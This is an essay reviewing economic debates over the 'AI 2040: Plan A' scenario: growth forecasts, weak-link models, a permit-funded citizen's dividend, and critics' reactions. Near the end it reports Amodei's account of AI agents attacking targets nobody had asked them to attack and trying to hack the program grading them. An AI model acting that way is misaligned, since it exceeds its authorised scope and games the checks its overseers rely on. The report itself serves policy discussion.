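Defenders of fast growth answer that full automation leaves no human task to hold back output. Jones and Tonetti agree. In their model, once machines can do every task, output depends only on the number and quality of machines, and growth explodes. But if people must always do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Their examples of such tasks include calming an elderly patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

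Some of these sound more permanent than others. A capable robot could presumably rewire a building, but many parents might refuse to leave a small child with a machine, no matter how good it was. The economy could still grow if childcare is what Restrepo calls supplementary work, meaning that the rest of the economy can grow without more of it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out what it would take for physical tasks to keep people necessary. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, tend to be hard for machines. If computing power is limited, people stay necessary as long as automating those tasks is expensive enough. If computing power grows without limit, people stay necessary only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, which is hard to believe of anything a human body can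 do. In a forecast for 2035, though, computing power is still limited, so expensive robots are enough to slow growth.

The dispute is about when machines will be able to do nearly everything cheaply. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

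The share of income that goes to chips and robots is one of several kinds of evidence that could show who is right before the 2030s end. If weak links hold back growth, this share should stay small or shrink as AI gets cheaper, as the share going to computers did. In the scenario, it would have to rise very steeply. A data-centre boom alone would not settle the question, because investors can spend heavily on chips that never earn much.

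Wages for physical work would be another clue. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models an economy in which AI takes over office work while physical work still needs people. In its most extreme case, wages outside office work in 2030 are 34% higher than they would be without AI, because this work has become scarce. If capable robots then arrived in large numbers, that advantage should disappear. The most direct evidence would be factories that make robots and chips, starting from raw materials, with hardly any people.

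### Krier on the jump from tasks to factories

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that the American economy will grow by 50% in 2032. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him as saying that the scenario's economic model moves "far too quickly" from AI that can perform tasks to robots that can replace almost all workers. The robots would have to be reliable, legal to use and properly integrated into organisations. They would then have to build more robots, chips and factories without people, which he calls "closed-loop reproduction of capital".

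Krier compares this kind of scenario to "a highly leveraged bet", because it stacks one disputed assumption on another. If each of those four steps independently had a 70% chance of happening on the scenario's schedule, the chance of all four would be 24%.

In reply, the AI Futures Project says that Krier only asserts that the economics are wrong and ignores its detailed arguments for fast adoption and growth. In the discussion below the reply, a member of the group adds that fast exponential growth follows easily once AI fully automates the supply chain for robots and chips, and guesses that Krier thinks such automation will never happen. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same question, supports the claim about growth, estimating that if AI did all the mental work, robot factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year.

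This answers Krier's last step much better than his earlier ones. Even if a factory can copy itself in a year, it may still wait three years for a permit. Someone who expects such delays can believe very fast growth will come eventually and still reject Plan A's dates. The dates matter a great deal to the promise of wealth in the 2030s. In the scenario, the American economy is about 100 times larger at the end of 2039 than at the start of 2032. If the same boom began five years later, the economy would be about five times larger by then.

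The same member of the group says that people who claim to disagree about real-world bottlenecks usually turn out to disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found nearly the opposite among experts. Most of the variation in the experts' long-run forecasts came from different views about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less came from different views about how fast AI would progress. However, the study's most advanced scenario falls short of the superintelligence the group has in mind, so part of the disagreement may be about capability.

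Krier also objects that forcing companies to publish their research would weaken their incentive to invent better algorithms. The group agrees but considers this an advantage, because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous algorithm. It expects AI at top-expert level to spread fast enough without further help. The group has therefore chosen to give up some growth, mostly in AI research.

### Hotz on parts that arrive late

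In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz, blogging as geohot (2026), argues from experience that smarter AI would not greatly speed up making and shipping hardware. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them to the board. A ship from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make with people "barely in the loop". Hotz also asks whether the scenario's data centre in the ocean takes barnacles into account.

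The waiting times Hotz gives are still compatible with very fast growth. A factory can start a new batch of chips every day even if each batch takes three months, so a long production time delays the output without limiting its amount. The number of machines can double in a year even if their chips spend three months in the factory and three weeks at sea. Breakdowns and surprises are a bigger problem. Builders of a new kind of factory often discover a fault only after months of running it, and if each round of fixes takes months, only a few rounds fit within a one-year doubling. Better AI could predict some faults, but it would have to learn about many others the same slow way Hotz did.

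### Ngo on the gap between tests and effects

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, argues that if someone had learned ten or twenty years ago how well today's AI would score on tests, they would probably have predicted a transformed world, with far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or mass unemployment among office workers. Ngo finds the real effects underwhelming, apart from the revenues of AI companies. He says anyone who forecasts a sudden leap should explain why the next decade won't show the same gap.

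He suggests a few explanations. AI may rely more on memory than people do, so tests may exaggerate how well it handles new situations. Weak links may slow its effects. Or AIs may have trouble building on each other's work, much as psychology has made little lasting progress despite many brilliant psychologists.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted and that AI had added more to economic growth than he had expected. He also counts AI's growing role in AI research as a real-world effect, and probably the most important one.

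AI's successes in mathematics do little to close the gap that Ngo describes, because a proof adds almost nothing to economic output.

### What surveys and models forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2.0% that official forecasters expect. The economists made this forecast even though they gave, on average, a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

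In the rapid case, AI surpasses all freelance programmers, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory. AI has to do all this as cheaply and reliably as people, though companies may not have adopted it yet. For this case, the experts as a whole forecast growth of about 4%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that a number of economists doubted any rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

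These numbers seem low for what the respondents were asked to imagine. If robots and AI could do most jobs as cheaply as people, the lack of a precedent would be weak evidence against rapid growth, because no country has ever had such machines. But robots that can assist in any factory are still some way from factories that run themselves, so the economy in the survey's scenario still has weak links.

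Korinek and colleagues also use a weak-links model, with a σ of 0.5. They consider three scenarios for 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of the economy's tasks and growth is 2.4%. In the substantial one, it affects 12% and growth is 5.4%. In the extreme one, it affects 30%, more than doubles productivity on those tasks and automates 90% of them. Growth is then 15.4%, and nearly 18% of office workers are unemployed because they cannot find other work quickly enough.

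Jones, a leading sceptic of explosive growth, co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links, so he thinks 15% growth within four years is at least worth modelling. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out robots, which could make growth much faster. It also leaves out catastrophes, which would slow it.

The same team asked about 11,000 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and fed the answers into the model, which gave a median growth of 5.3%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public to forecast growth directly, the forecast was 2.5%. Ordinary people seem to expect AI abilities that, according to the model, would produce about twice as much growth as they predict. Either they doubt that AI will change the economy as much as the model suggests, or they have not thought through what their expectations imply.

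RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two policies by simulating 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, drawing uncertain inputs from wide ranges. If AI remains a tool that helps people, growth averages 2.0% a year. If AI agents can work and do research independently, it averages 5.8%, with a median of 4.6%, and the economy ends up about 3.6 times larger than with tools alone. In some runs, where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, annual growth is more than 25 percentage points higher than with tools alone. The average depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, which Sytsma varies by a factor of a thousand. The model also leaves out electricity shortages and assumes that the agents are safe.

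Epoch AI's model of automation gives higher growth. *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that the model's world economy grows by 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks, even with added obstacles such as workers who are slow to change jobs. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, the speakers projected 10% growth by 2035 and joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low. Bayesian Investor finds Plan A's figures high and guesses 30% to 60% a year under the restrictions that its author expects by default.

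| Source | What AI can do | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | Whatever each person expects | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% |
| Sytsma | Work and do research without people | 5.8% on average |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | Improve everywhere as computers have | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Epoch AI, with obstacles | 40% of tasks | 12% (world) |
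| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | 30% of tasks by 2030, without robots | 15.4% in 2030 |
| Bayesian Investor | Whatever the expected default restrictions allow | 30–60% |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Nearly all tasks by 2035 | Over 80% from 2033 |

Many of these economists cite and work with one another, so their forecasts are not independent. Even so, growth in the models rises with the amount of work machines can do. Models in which machines do only about a third of all tasks cannot refute a forecast in which they do nearly all of them. Judging by the models, growth near 80% would need almost complete automation, including robots. The economists in the survey would probably not expect such growth even then.

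### If growth is much lower

James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, thinks the economic argument "isn't great". In *Superintelligence soon* (2026), he argues that if a key premise of a scenario is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. He bases this rule on the old legal idea that a jury may disregard a witness who lies about one important fact.

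The rule works for premises that everything else depends on. It applies poorly to the 80% growth forecast, because the case for delaying superintelligence rests on the danger. Someone could lower the forecast to 3% and still want governments to stop an unsafe race. Mowshowitz expects people to condense Plan A into five points, starting with slowing AI down and making a deal with China and ending with the speed of change.

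Lower growth from AI can even strengthen the case for caution. In Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction, people should accept an extinction risk of up to about 1.7% a year if AI adds 10 percentage points to growth, but only about 0.3% if it adds 2 points, as the experts' forecast for rapid progress implies.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. AI has to strengthen nearly every link to make an economy much richer, but someone who wants to do harm has to break only one. An AI that programs very well but can't do plumbing could still help a criminal hack the financial system.

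The promise of prosperity depends much more on the growth rate. At 15% a year, the economy would quadruple in about ten years, and Alexander could still offer Tyler Cowen the growth of more than 10% that Cowen asked for. At 3.5%, Americans would be about 16% richer after ten years than at 2%. That would be welcome, but it falls well short of the "massive surplus" that was supposed to satisfy everyone, and few accelerationists would accept foreign inspectors and limits on robots in exchange for it.

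If growth stays low, one can still make the more modest argument that waiting sacrifices little. If weak links hold back expert-level AI, they will also hold back a superintelligence, at least until it invents ways around them. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited mental work would raise output by between a fifth and a half, and Plan A already allows a good deal of that work before 2040. Someone who doubts explosive growth therefore has less reason to fear the delay than someone who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich. Sytsma estimates that giving up autonomous AI through 2045 would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of present American output. Plan A gives up much less, because it allows expert-level agents to work. These figures leave out most of the value of longer lives, so a growth sceptic who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing could still object to waiting.

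Slowing AI is less urgent if bottlenecks hold back AI research as much as the rest of the economy, because superintelligence would then be further away. Ngo expects something like this, with the AI industry gaining power gradually over ten or twenty years. But AI research happens mostly on computers, so it probably has fewer bottlenecks than most work, and AI could become dangerous while the economy still looks ordinary.

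In that world, governments would have good reason to adopt Plan A but less money to keep other countries in it. The plan counts on those countries joining partly for a share of the gains, and growth of 3% or 4% would leave little to share.

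## Who receives the wealth when few people work

In a footnote to the scenario, the AI Futures Project forecasts that the average person's real wealth will rise about 200-fold in the 2030s, the same factor as the world economy, because the population hardly grows and governments pay a citizen's dividend. The first reason is enough to explain the rise in the average, which would be just as large if one person owned everything. The dividend matters to the typical person, who loses their current income in the scenario.

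Most people get their share of economic growth through their pay. Restrepo finds that once AI can do all the work, wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to do the same job. A translator can't charge more than it costs to run an AI that translates equally well. The economy keeps growing as companies add compute, but pay doesn't keep up, so workers' share of income falls toward zero.

Workers can receive a smaller share of income without becoming poorer. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that a small share of a much larger economy can be worth more than a large share of a small one, and concludes that AI probably won't require massive redistribution. Plan A's figures partly support this. They put the American economy in 2035 at about nine times its 2031 size. Workers now get about 60% of all income, but about 7% of that larger economy would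 pay them as much in total as they would have earned with ordinary growth of 2% a year. In Plan A, people still do about 15% of the work by value in 2035. If 60% of income still goes to whoever does the work, human or machine, people would earn about 9% of all income, which is more than the 7% needed to match ordinary growth.

But that money would go to the people who still had jobs, and there would soon be very few of them. 80,000 Hours reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, compared with almost half today, or about 60% of adults. If the fall took five years, more than two million jobs would disappear every month. In the recession of 2008–09, the country lost nearly nine million jobs in about two years. Kokotajlo thinks approximately all jobs are at risk, except those where customers want a human touch, such as making things by hand. But not all of the job losses would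 be involuntary, because many people would quit if the government paid them enough to live very well.

### The size of the dividend

The dividend comes from permits for robots and AI chips, which governments auction to companies, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*. The companies recover some of the cost by charging customers more for robot-made goods than they would if anyone could run a robot. The American government distributes most of the fees equally among all American adults, so part of the dividend returns what people paid in higher prices. Rich people spend more but get the same payment, so poorer people gain most relative to what they put in.

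Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario as giving each adult $45,000 in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million by 2040. A couple's payments in the first year would roughly match what a typical American household earns now.

Alexander gives different figures in *Introducing Plan A*: $25,000 in 2033, which he says is the dividend's first year, and $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's figures are the better ones to use. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* also gives $45,000 for 2032, and Séb Krier's critique also gives $1 million for 2035. Benzinga's figures also fit better with how the dividend works. Alexander says the government pegs it to compute, and the scenario limits growth in compute production to fourfold a year. Rising from $45,000 to $1 million in three years requires growth of about 2.8 times a year, while Alexander's figures require eightfold growth. He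 may have taken them from an earlier draft.

All these amounts are adjusted for falling prices. Robots make most goods so cheaply that an ordinary dollar buys far more in 2035 than now. If prices had fallen by 90%, a payment of $100,000 would buy what $1 million buys today, so it would appear in the scenario as $1 million. The adjustment works well for cars and clothes but not for land, which gets more expensive.

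### Whether permits could pay for it

Krier doubts the growth forecast in general and is especially sceptical that permit revenue alone could provide $1 million per American in 2035. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* defends the growth forecast but does not work out whether the permits would raise enough.

The rough check in the table assumes 270 million American adults and an economy that produces $32 trillion now, grows by 3% a year until 2031, and then follows the scenario, growing by 50% in 2032 and 82% a year after that.

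| Year | Dividend per adult | Total cost | Size of the economy | Cost as share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $12 trillion | $56 trillion | 22% |
| 2035 | $1 million | $270 trillion | $335 trillion | 81% |
| 2040 | $10 million | $2,700 trillion | $6,700 trillion | 40% |

At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would raise $16 trillion in 2032, before any sales of compute permits. But the average robot does at most half of a person's work that year, which is worth about $50,000 at present rates of pay, so no company would pay $200,000 for a one-year permit. A permit at that price would have to last several years, and companies would mostly be buying permits for new robots. If the number of robots had quadrupled during the year, 60 million would be new, and their permits would raise $12 trillion. That would just cover the dividend, but the government would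 need to sell a great many new permits every year.

The figure for 2035 is much harder to believe. AIs and robots do about 85% of the work by then, so the fees would have to take nearly everything the machines earned. That would leave companies very little, yet "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that AI companies will be the biggest winners in an economy transformed by AI. The numbers might still be consistent if the dividend and the economy are measured in different prices. If robot-made goods become cheap much faster than everything else, $1 million worth of them at old prices could cost far less than 81% of the economy.

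People could live well on much less than they receive in the scenario. A tenth of the 2035 dividend would cost 8% of the economy and give every adult $100,000, which is more than most Americans earn now. But if growth were as low as most economists expect, even this smaller dividend would be unaffordable.

### Political power without jobs

Kokotajlo worries that people who lose their jobs will lose power as well as money. He told 80,000 Hours that people's influence comes from their money, their work for the economy and the army, and the possibility that they will move abroad if they are unhappy, as well as from their votes. If machines do all the useful work, people become "just mouths to feed", and a government has less reason to care about them.

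Alaska is a small example of the danger that a government will cut the dividend it pays its people. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the courts later upheld the cut. Alaskans could live with that because most of them had other income, whereas in Plan A the dividend is almost all that most people have.

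Rich democracies already pay large pensions to people who no longer work, and politicians are afraid to cut them because pensioners vote. This suggests that votes can protect people without jobs as long as elections stay fair. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and could go on strike. People living on the dividend would have no such allies.

Kokotajlo's answer combines the dividend with measures to keep voters well informed and leaders honest. AI tools would help people follow what their politicians are doing, and published research would make it hard to build AIs with hidden loyalties. The scenario also includes reliable lie detectors, and voters start pressing politicians to take tests about their past actions and plans. Kokotajlo admits that powerful people might use lie detectors to find and remove potential whistleblowers. He would still allow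 them, because if governments banned them, one government might secretly build its own and be the only one to have them.

In Kokotajlo's account, the lie detectors arrive only in the mid-2030s, when machines already do most of the work. Until then, people would depend mainly on ordinary elections and the transparency rules. *Plan A by AI 2040* puts the chance that lie detection will be reliable in time at around 70%. Kokotajlo conceded that his answers on jobs and war might be unsatisfying.

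Krier thinks Plan A focuses too much on the danger from companies and too little on the danger from the state, which was responsible for most of the worst oppression in the past. Plan A would give governments control over research and over a very large source of income. The authors reply that the American government can already take over an AI company or block its products, and that transparency would let the public see what the government does. One of them argues that tradable permits are about the most libertarian way to limit robots, but accepts that government involvement is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects it to go badly. A government that depends on permit fees might also keep the limits tight after they had stopped making anyone safer, because it earns more when permits are scarce.

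Ownership might protect people better than payments. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* compares a basic income with a public wealth fund, which owns shares in companies, and universal basic capital, which gives shares to each citizen directly. The fund and universal basic capital would both give people more control over companies than a basic income would, because shareholders can vote. In an extreme version, each citizen owns some physical equipment, such as a robot, with a kill switch. One person who switched off a robot would only lose its income, but millions doing it together would have something like the power to strike. Plan A also uses kill switches, but it gives them to rival governments.

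### Other ways to share the money

AI companies have also made proposals, which would begin more gently. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarizes a three-stage plan from Anthropic. The government would set up capital accounts and wage insurance now, and expand unemployment benefits if joblessness reached the level of a recession. It would make payments like a basic income, and find new things to tax, only if unemployment became worse than ever before. Waiting until then would avoid paying people who can still earn a living, but if two million jobs were disappearing each month, Congress would have very little time to pass the last stage. Plan A starts paying in 2032, when people still do about 80% of the work, and the payments grow as machines take over. Even that could be late, since *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a large shock to jobs in 2031 if governments do nothing to prevent it.

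*Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes a 13-page plan that OpenAI published in April. Under the plan, AI companies would help pay for a national fund that gives every American a stake in AI's growth. The government would tax capital gains more and payrolls less, and employers would try four-day weeks at full pay. Shorter weeks would spread the remaining work over more people, which helps while there is still plenty of work. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, has proposed an AI dividend that would act as insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*.

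Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would make the biggest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares, which a public fund would hold to pay everyone dividends, as Santens explains in *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*. Citizens would be in a stronger position than if they relied on permit fees, because the fund would own part of the companies. But the fund would do well only if AI companies made large profits, and Plan A would reduce those by forcing companies to publish their research and letting rivals catch up. Plan A makes the right to run a machine scarce, so a government would probably raise more by selling permits than by owning shares in AI companies.

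### Whether people would want this life

Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether people would experience the late 2030s as positive. "Oh, no," he replied. "I think it's going to be very bewildering and scary." He expects people to be happy about the wealth, which more than meets their material needs, but thinks the social changes could turn out very well or very badly depending on policy. Rodriguez said the idea of living through it excited and frightened her, and that she was terrified for her children.

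Brookings notes that some proposals would temporarily replace people's income but not the purpose and dignity they get from a job. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* rejects any plan that gives up on work or is neutral about it. It argues that governments should steer AI toward making jobs better and create new ones where jobs disappear, an approach it calls a "people with purpose preference".

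Many retired people live happily without a job, and losing one would probably be less shameful if almost everybody else had lost theirs too. But retired people have usually worked first, and nobody knows how people would do if they had never expected to work. In the scenario, a whole country has about five years to learn this.

Kokotajlo said governments can go more slowly, and should pause for longer if life became too chaotic and everyone was really scared. A longer pause would delay superintelligence but do little to save jobs, because most people stop working during the pause itself, as companies make more copies of existing AI. To keep people in work, governments would have to allow fewer robots and less compute, and accept slower growth. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, there is some risk that limits on robots would divide the American parties, with Democrats demanding strict limits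 to protect jobs and Republicans wanting looser ones to create wealth.

### People in other countries

The American government in the scenario also pays about four billion adults in other countries, excluding China. Benzinga reports that they get an average of $1,200 a year at first and $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it has its own AI boom, so its government decides what ordinary Chinese people receive.

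For the poorest people, $1,200 a year would be life-changing. It is slightly more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. The total would be $4.8 trillion a year, over twenty times what rich countries now give in official aid.

Even so, Americans would pull far ahead. An American's dividend would start at about 37 times a foreigner's and reach 100 times by 2035. By comparison, average income in America is now roughly eight or nine times the average outside America and China.

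Besides money, other countries get access to the AIs, and some get data centres on their territory. Kokotajlo thinks sharing also makes war less likely. He asked Rodriguez to imagine being Vladimir Putin if American companies had taken all the jobs in Russia and American AIs might soon find a way to counter its nuclear weapons. A country in that position might decide to fight while it still could.

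But foreigners would have even less protection than Americans if a new Congress ended the payments to save money, because they can't vote in American elections. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system to share concentrated AI wealth. If this system had its own income, such as a fixed share of every country's permit fees, it would not depend on one legislature. But the United States would have to give up control of some of the money, and *AI 2040: Plan A* doubts that American voters would agree even to equal payments.

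## How supporters and opponents received the argument

The promise of wealth could persuade only people who heard about it, and many did not. In his roundup of reactions, Mowshowitz expected that most people who discussed Plan A would never read it. He predicted that five of its points would still get attention, listed here from most to least: slow AI down, make a deal with China to do it, monitor the world's main stocks of compute, threaten to destroy that compute if the deal fails, and expect everything to happen very fast anyway, with vast economic growth before superintelligence.

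Under a "new warning" headline, Axios opened by reducing the advice in AI 2040: Plan A to "slow everything down". Mowshowitz thought this summary was technically right but easy to misunderstand. Axios did quote the authors on companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely", but the only economic effect it mentioned was mass job loss, one of the problems a slower timeline is supposed to soften. The next day, an opinion piece in Semafor stressed growth.

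Mowshowitz thinks AI 2040: Plan A would probably have spread better if it had forecast less growth in the 2030s, though he defends the authors for describing what they really expect. He says the main criticism is that superintelligence is not coming soon. He also lists over-optimistic economics among the ten most common criticisms, so the forecast of wealth gave some readers a reason to distrust the plan.

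### Readers who want faster progress

Alexander had aimed his argument from surplus at people like the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen reposted a criticism by Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress. Tabarrok asked whether the best plan was still to "pause and let us figure out what to do", and said that events had removed whatever credibility that plan once had.

He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and nothing like it existed in 2023. In his view, companies have made AI safer while making it more capable, and they will continue to do so because customers want AI that follows instructions. He would not sacrifice property rights or give new institutions a lot of power without an extremely clear account of the risks and the solutions.

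Larsen replied, "That's not the plan we recommend." Under Plan A, he said, companies would quickly scale AI to top-expert level and pause only then, while AI is transforming the world. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation is still "Buy Time", so that researchers can perhaps someday solve the problems the authors see.

Both had a point. AI in the scenario keeps improving for years at roughly its historical pace, which most people wouldn't call a pause. But Larsen left out the six-month stop in 2029, and "quickly" is accurate only if the scenario is compared with a freeze rather than a race.

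Tabarrok worried about property and institutions, and a higher growth forecast would not relieve that worry. Neither he nor Larsen argued about whether a slowdown would make people richer or poorer.

Ngo suspects that Plan A offers this audience faster change than it wants. He doubts that anybody would like to see what the scenario describes as five centuries of scientific progress in five years. He thinks even committed accelerationists would find that destabilising, and that many of them favour speed because they don't expect things to go so fast. If he is right, Alexander's offer to Cowen of growth above 100% a year could alarm the people it was meant to appeal to.

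### Liberty and property

Ramez Naam went through the plan's restrictions one by one and concluded that they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". Another reader pointed out that it contains many safeguards against authoritarianism. Naam accepted that the authors meant well but said that much of the twentieth century had gone wrong in the same way. He supports more transparency and outside audits of AI companies, and said he would change his mind about the plan if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs that could plausibly want to do harm.

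Mowshowitz replied that Naam was comparing Plan A with a world in which companies race ahead without restrictions and nothing goes seriously wrong. He also argued that free countries already restrict people more severely and for worse reasons, citing the war on drugs, income tax reporting and the response to Covid. The first reply is better, because the second doesn't answer someone who opposes both lockdowns and Plan A.

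Krier made the most detailed case against giving the state this much power, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length. He objects that taps on data centre networks and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would give governments tools for repression, and that Plan A barely addresses how officials might abuse them. He says the inspections would show whether a country was breaking the deal but would not stop officials from misusing their powers. If AI companies have too much power, he argues, the solution "is not to simply switch the actor who gets the reins". He would rather let societies work things out by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

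More growth would not resolve this objection, because in Plan A much of the money from growth passes through the government. Krier objects to the permit fees, which he calls "state-administered scarcity rents", and a bigger boom would raise them.

The authors respond to Krier that the plan spreads power among more companies and countries. They argue that the American government can already see what happens inside data centres if it wants to, so the taps would mainly let the public and other countries see it too. When regulators banned a dangerous training method, they would have to publish the evidence, and anyone could check their work. The authors also argue that Plan A allows more trial and error, because people would have ten years to make mistakes and learn from them, while in a race they might have a few months.

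This is a good answer to the fear of secret abuse in the United States, but it has gaps. In the scenario, the Chinese public also watches what its regulators do, and Krier asked whether the authors know how the Chinese state works. They dismissed most of Krier's paragraph as name-calling and did not answer the question. A commenter objected that the government's existing powers over AI companies are weaker than the authors suggest, because using them uses up a great deal of political capital and the government might lose in court.

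In the discussion below the response, a member of the group also conceded that total research transparency is not a "load bearing" part of Plan A and that looser rules would be compatible with it. But the reply to Krier relies heavily on transparency. With looser rules, outsiders would see less of what companies and regulators were doing, which would make Krier's worry harder to answer.

The authors lost some sympathy because of their tone. One reader counted 16 quotations from Krier under the heading "False Representations" and thought some were ordinary disagreements. Another found the response "too angry" and came away with a better opinion of Krier.

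Krier and Mowshowitz also disagree about why people react to the plan as they do. Krier thinks their reactions depend on whether they most fear a takeover by AIs, companies or governments. Mowshowitz thinks it depends on whether they expect superintelligence, and says that those who equate any control of compute with dictatorship mostly do not expect superintelligence soon. But one commenter on the response to Krier firmly believes in superintelligence, and gave that belief as a reason for being sceptical of Plan A.

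### Whether money would buy consent

Other critics thought the plan would fail politically, however rich it made people. Kyle Corbitt found the technology plausible but could not see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, "no matter how good the economics are". Mowshowitz replied that this was not an especially hard part of the problem, as long as the economics worked out.

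The commentator Yishan argued that China might accept equality with America in AI but would reject any deal that made American superiority permanent. Another commentator, Prakash, added that America would insist on staying ahead. Growth cannot settle that dispute, because only one country can lead even if both become richer. Mowshowitz agreed that if Yishan was right, there might be no deal that both sides could accept. He still hoped for one, because each country would have so much to gain and peace treaties often contain concessions that had looked impossible. His reasoning applies Alexander's argument from surplus to diplomacy, and it works only if governments care more about what they gain than about their rank.

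### Praise from people worried about AI

People who already feared superintelligence received Plan A much more warmly. "Finally, a positive path," wrote one reader, Andres Rosa. Eli Tyre called it the most thorough plan he knew of, but said it was his best guess mainly because it had few serious competitors. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, did not agree with everything but loved the push for transparency and wide access to AI, since people often take safety to mean keeping the best models in a few hands. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought the plan depended on too many unlikely things going right, but then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and that the plan was the best anyone had.

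Of the fourteen or so short reactions in Mowshowitz's first batch, only Andy Masley's discusses growth, and he treats it as an assumption to test. Masley has no firm view on how hard alignment is or what AI will do to the economy, but he was surprised by how difficult it was to find flaws in the conclusions once he accepted the premises. The others saw the plan as positive because it described a way to survive. Soares, who doubts that the plan would work, praised it for much the same reason.

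Ngo mainly complains that readers cannot tell which parts of the scenario the authors want and which they merely expect. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and asks, for example, whether the authors consider the handover to AIs in 2040 the best possible future, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to win support for. He would prefer a far slower handover, because in the scenario AI alignment becomes a science only in 2038, and he thinks most people could not understand and agree to such a change within two years.

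Ngo regards the promise of prosperity as a political choice, because anyone describing a hopeful future has to decide how hopeful to make it. To reassure accelerationists, AI 2040: Plan A stresses how fast everything moves during the slowdown, and it ends up recommending faster progress than almost anyone else supports. Ngo worries that opponents can now portray even committed safety advocates as wanting rapid progress, which would make a slower path look politically impossible.

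He advised the group to remove every date after the deal. Instead they put one in the title, and he expects many people to remember only that Plan A gives power to AIs by 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed because he thought critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. Krier shared Ngo's complaint and added that so much detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. In reply, the authors pointed to a supplement on their assumptions and defended the format because it had often forced them to choose between ideas they liked.

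### Amodei changes his mind

On 12 September, two months after Plan A came out, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he writes that companies must slow the pace at which they make AI more capable. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, had earlier described the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable".

He opens with the benefits of AI, which he believes could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He gives these as his reasons for building AI, and cites two dangers as his reasons for slowing down.

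The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which, by Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

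Amodei does not mention Plan A among the things that convinced him. Both his proposal and the plan include outside inspection and an attempt to reach agreement with China, but this overlap and the timing are not enough to show that the plan influenced him.

He proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

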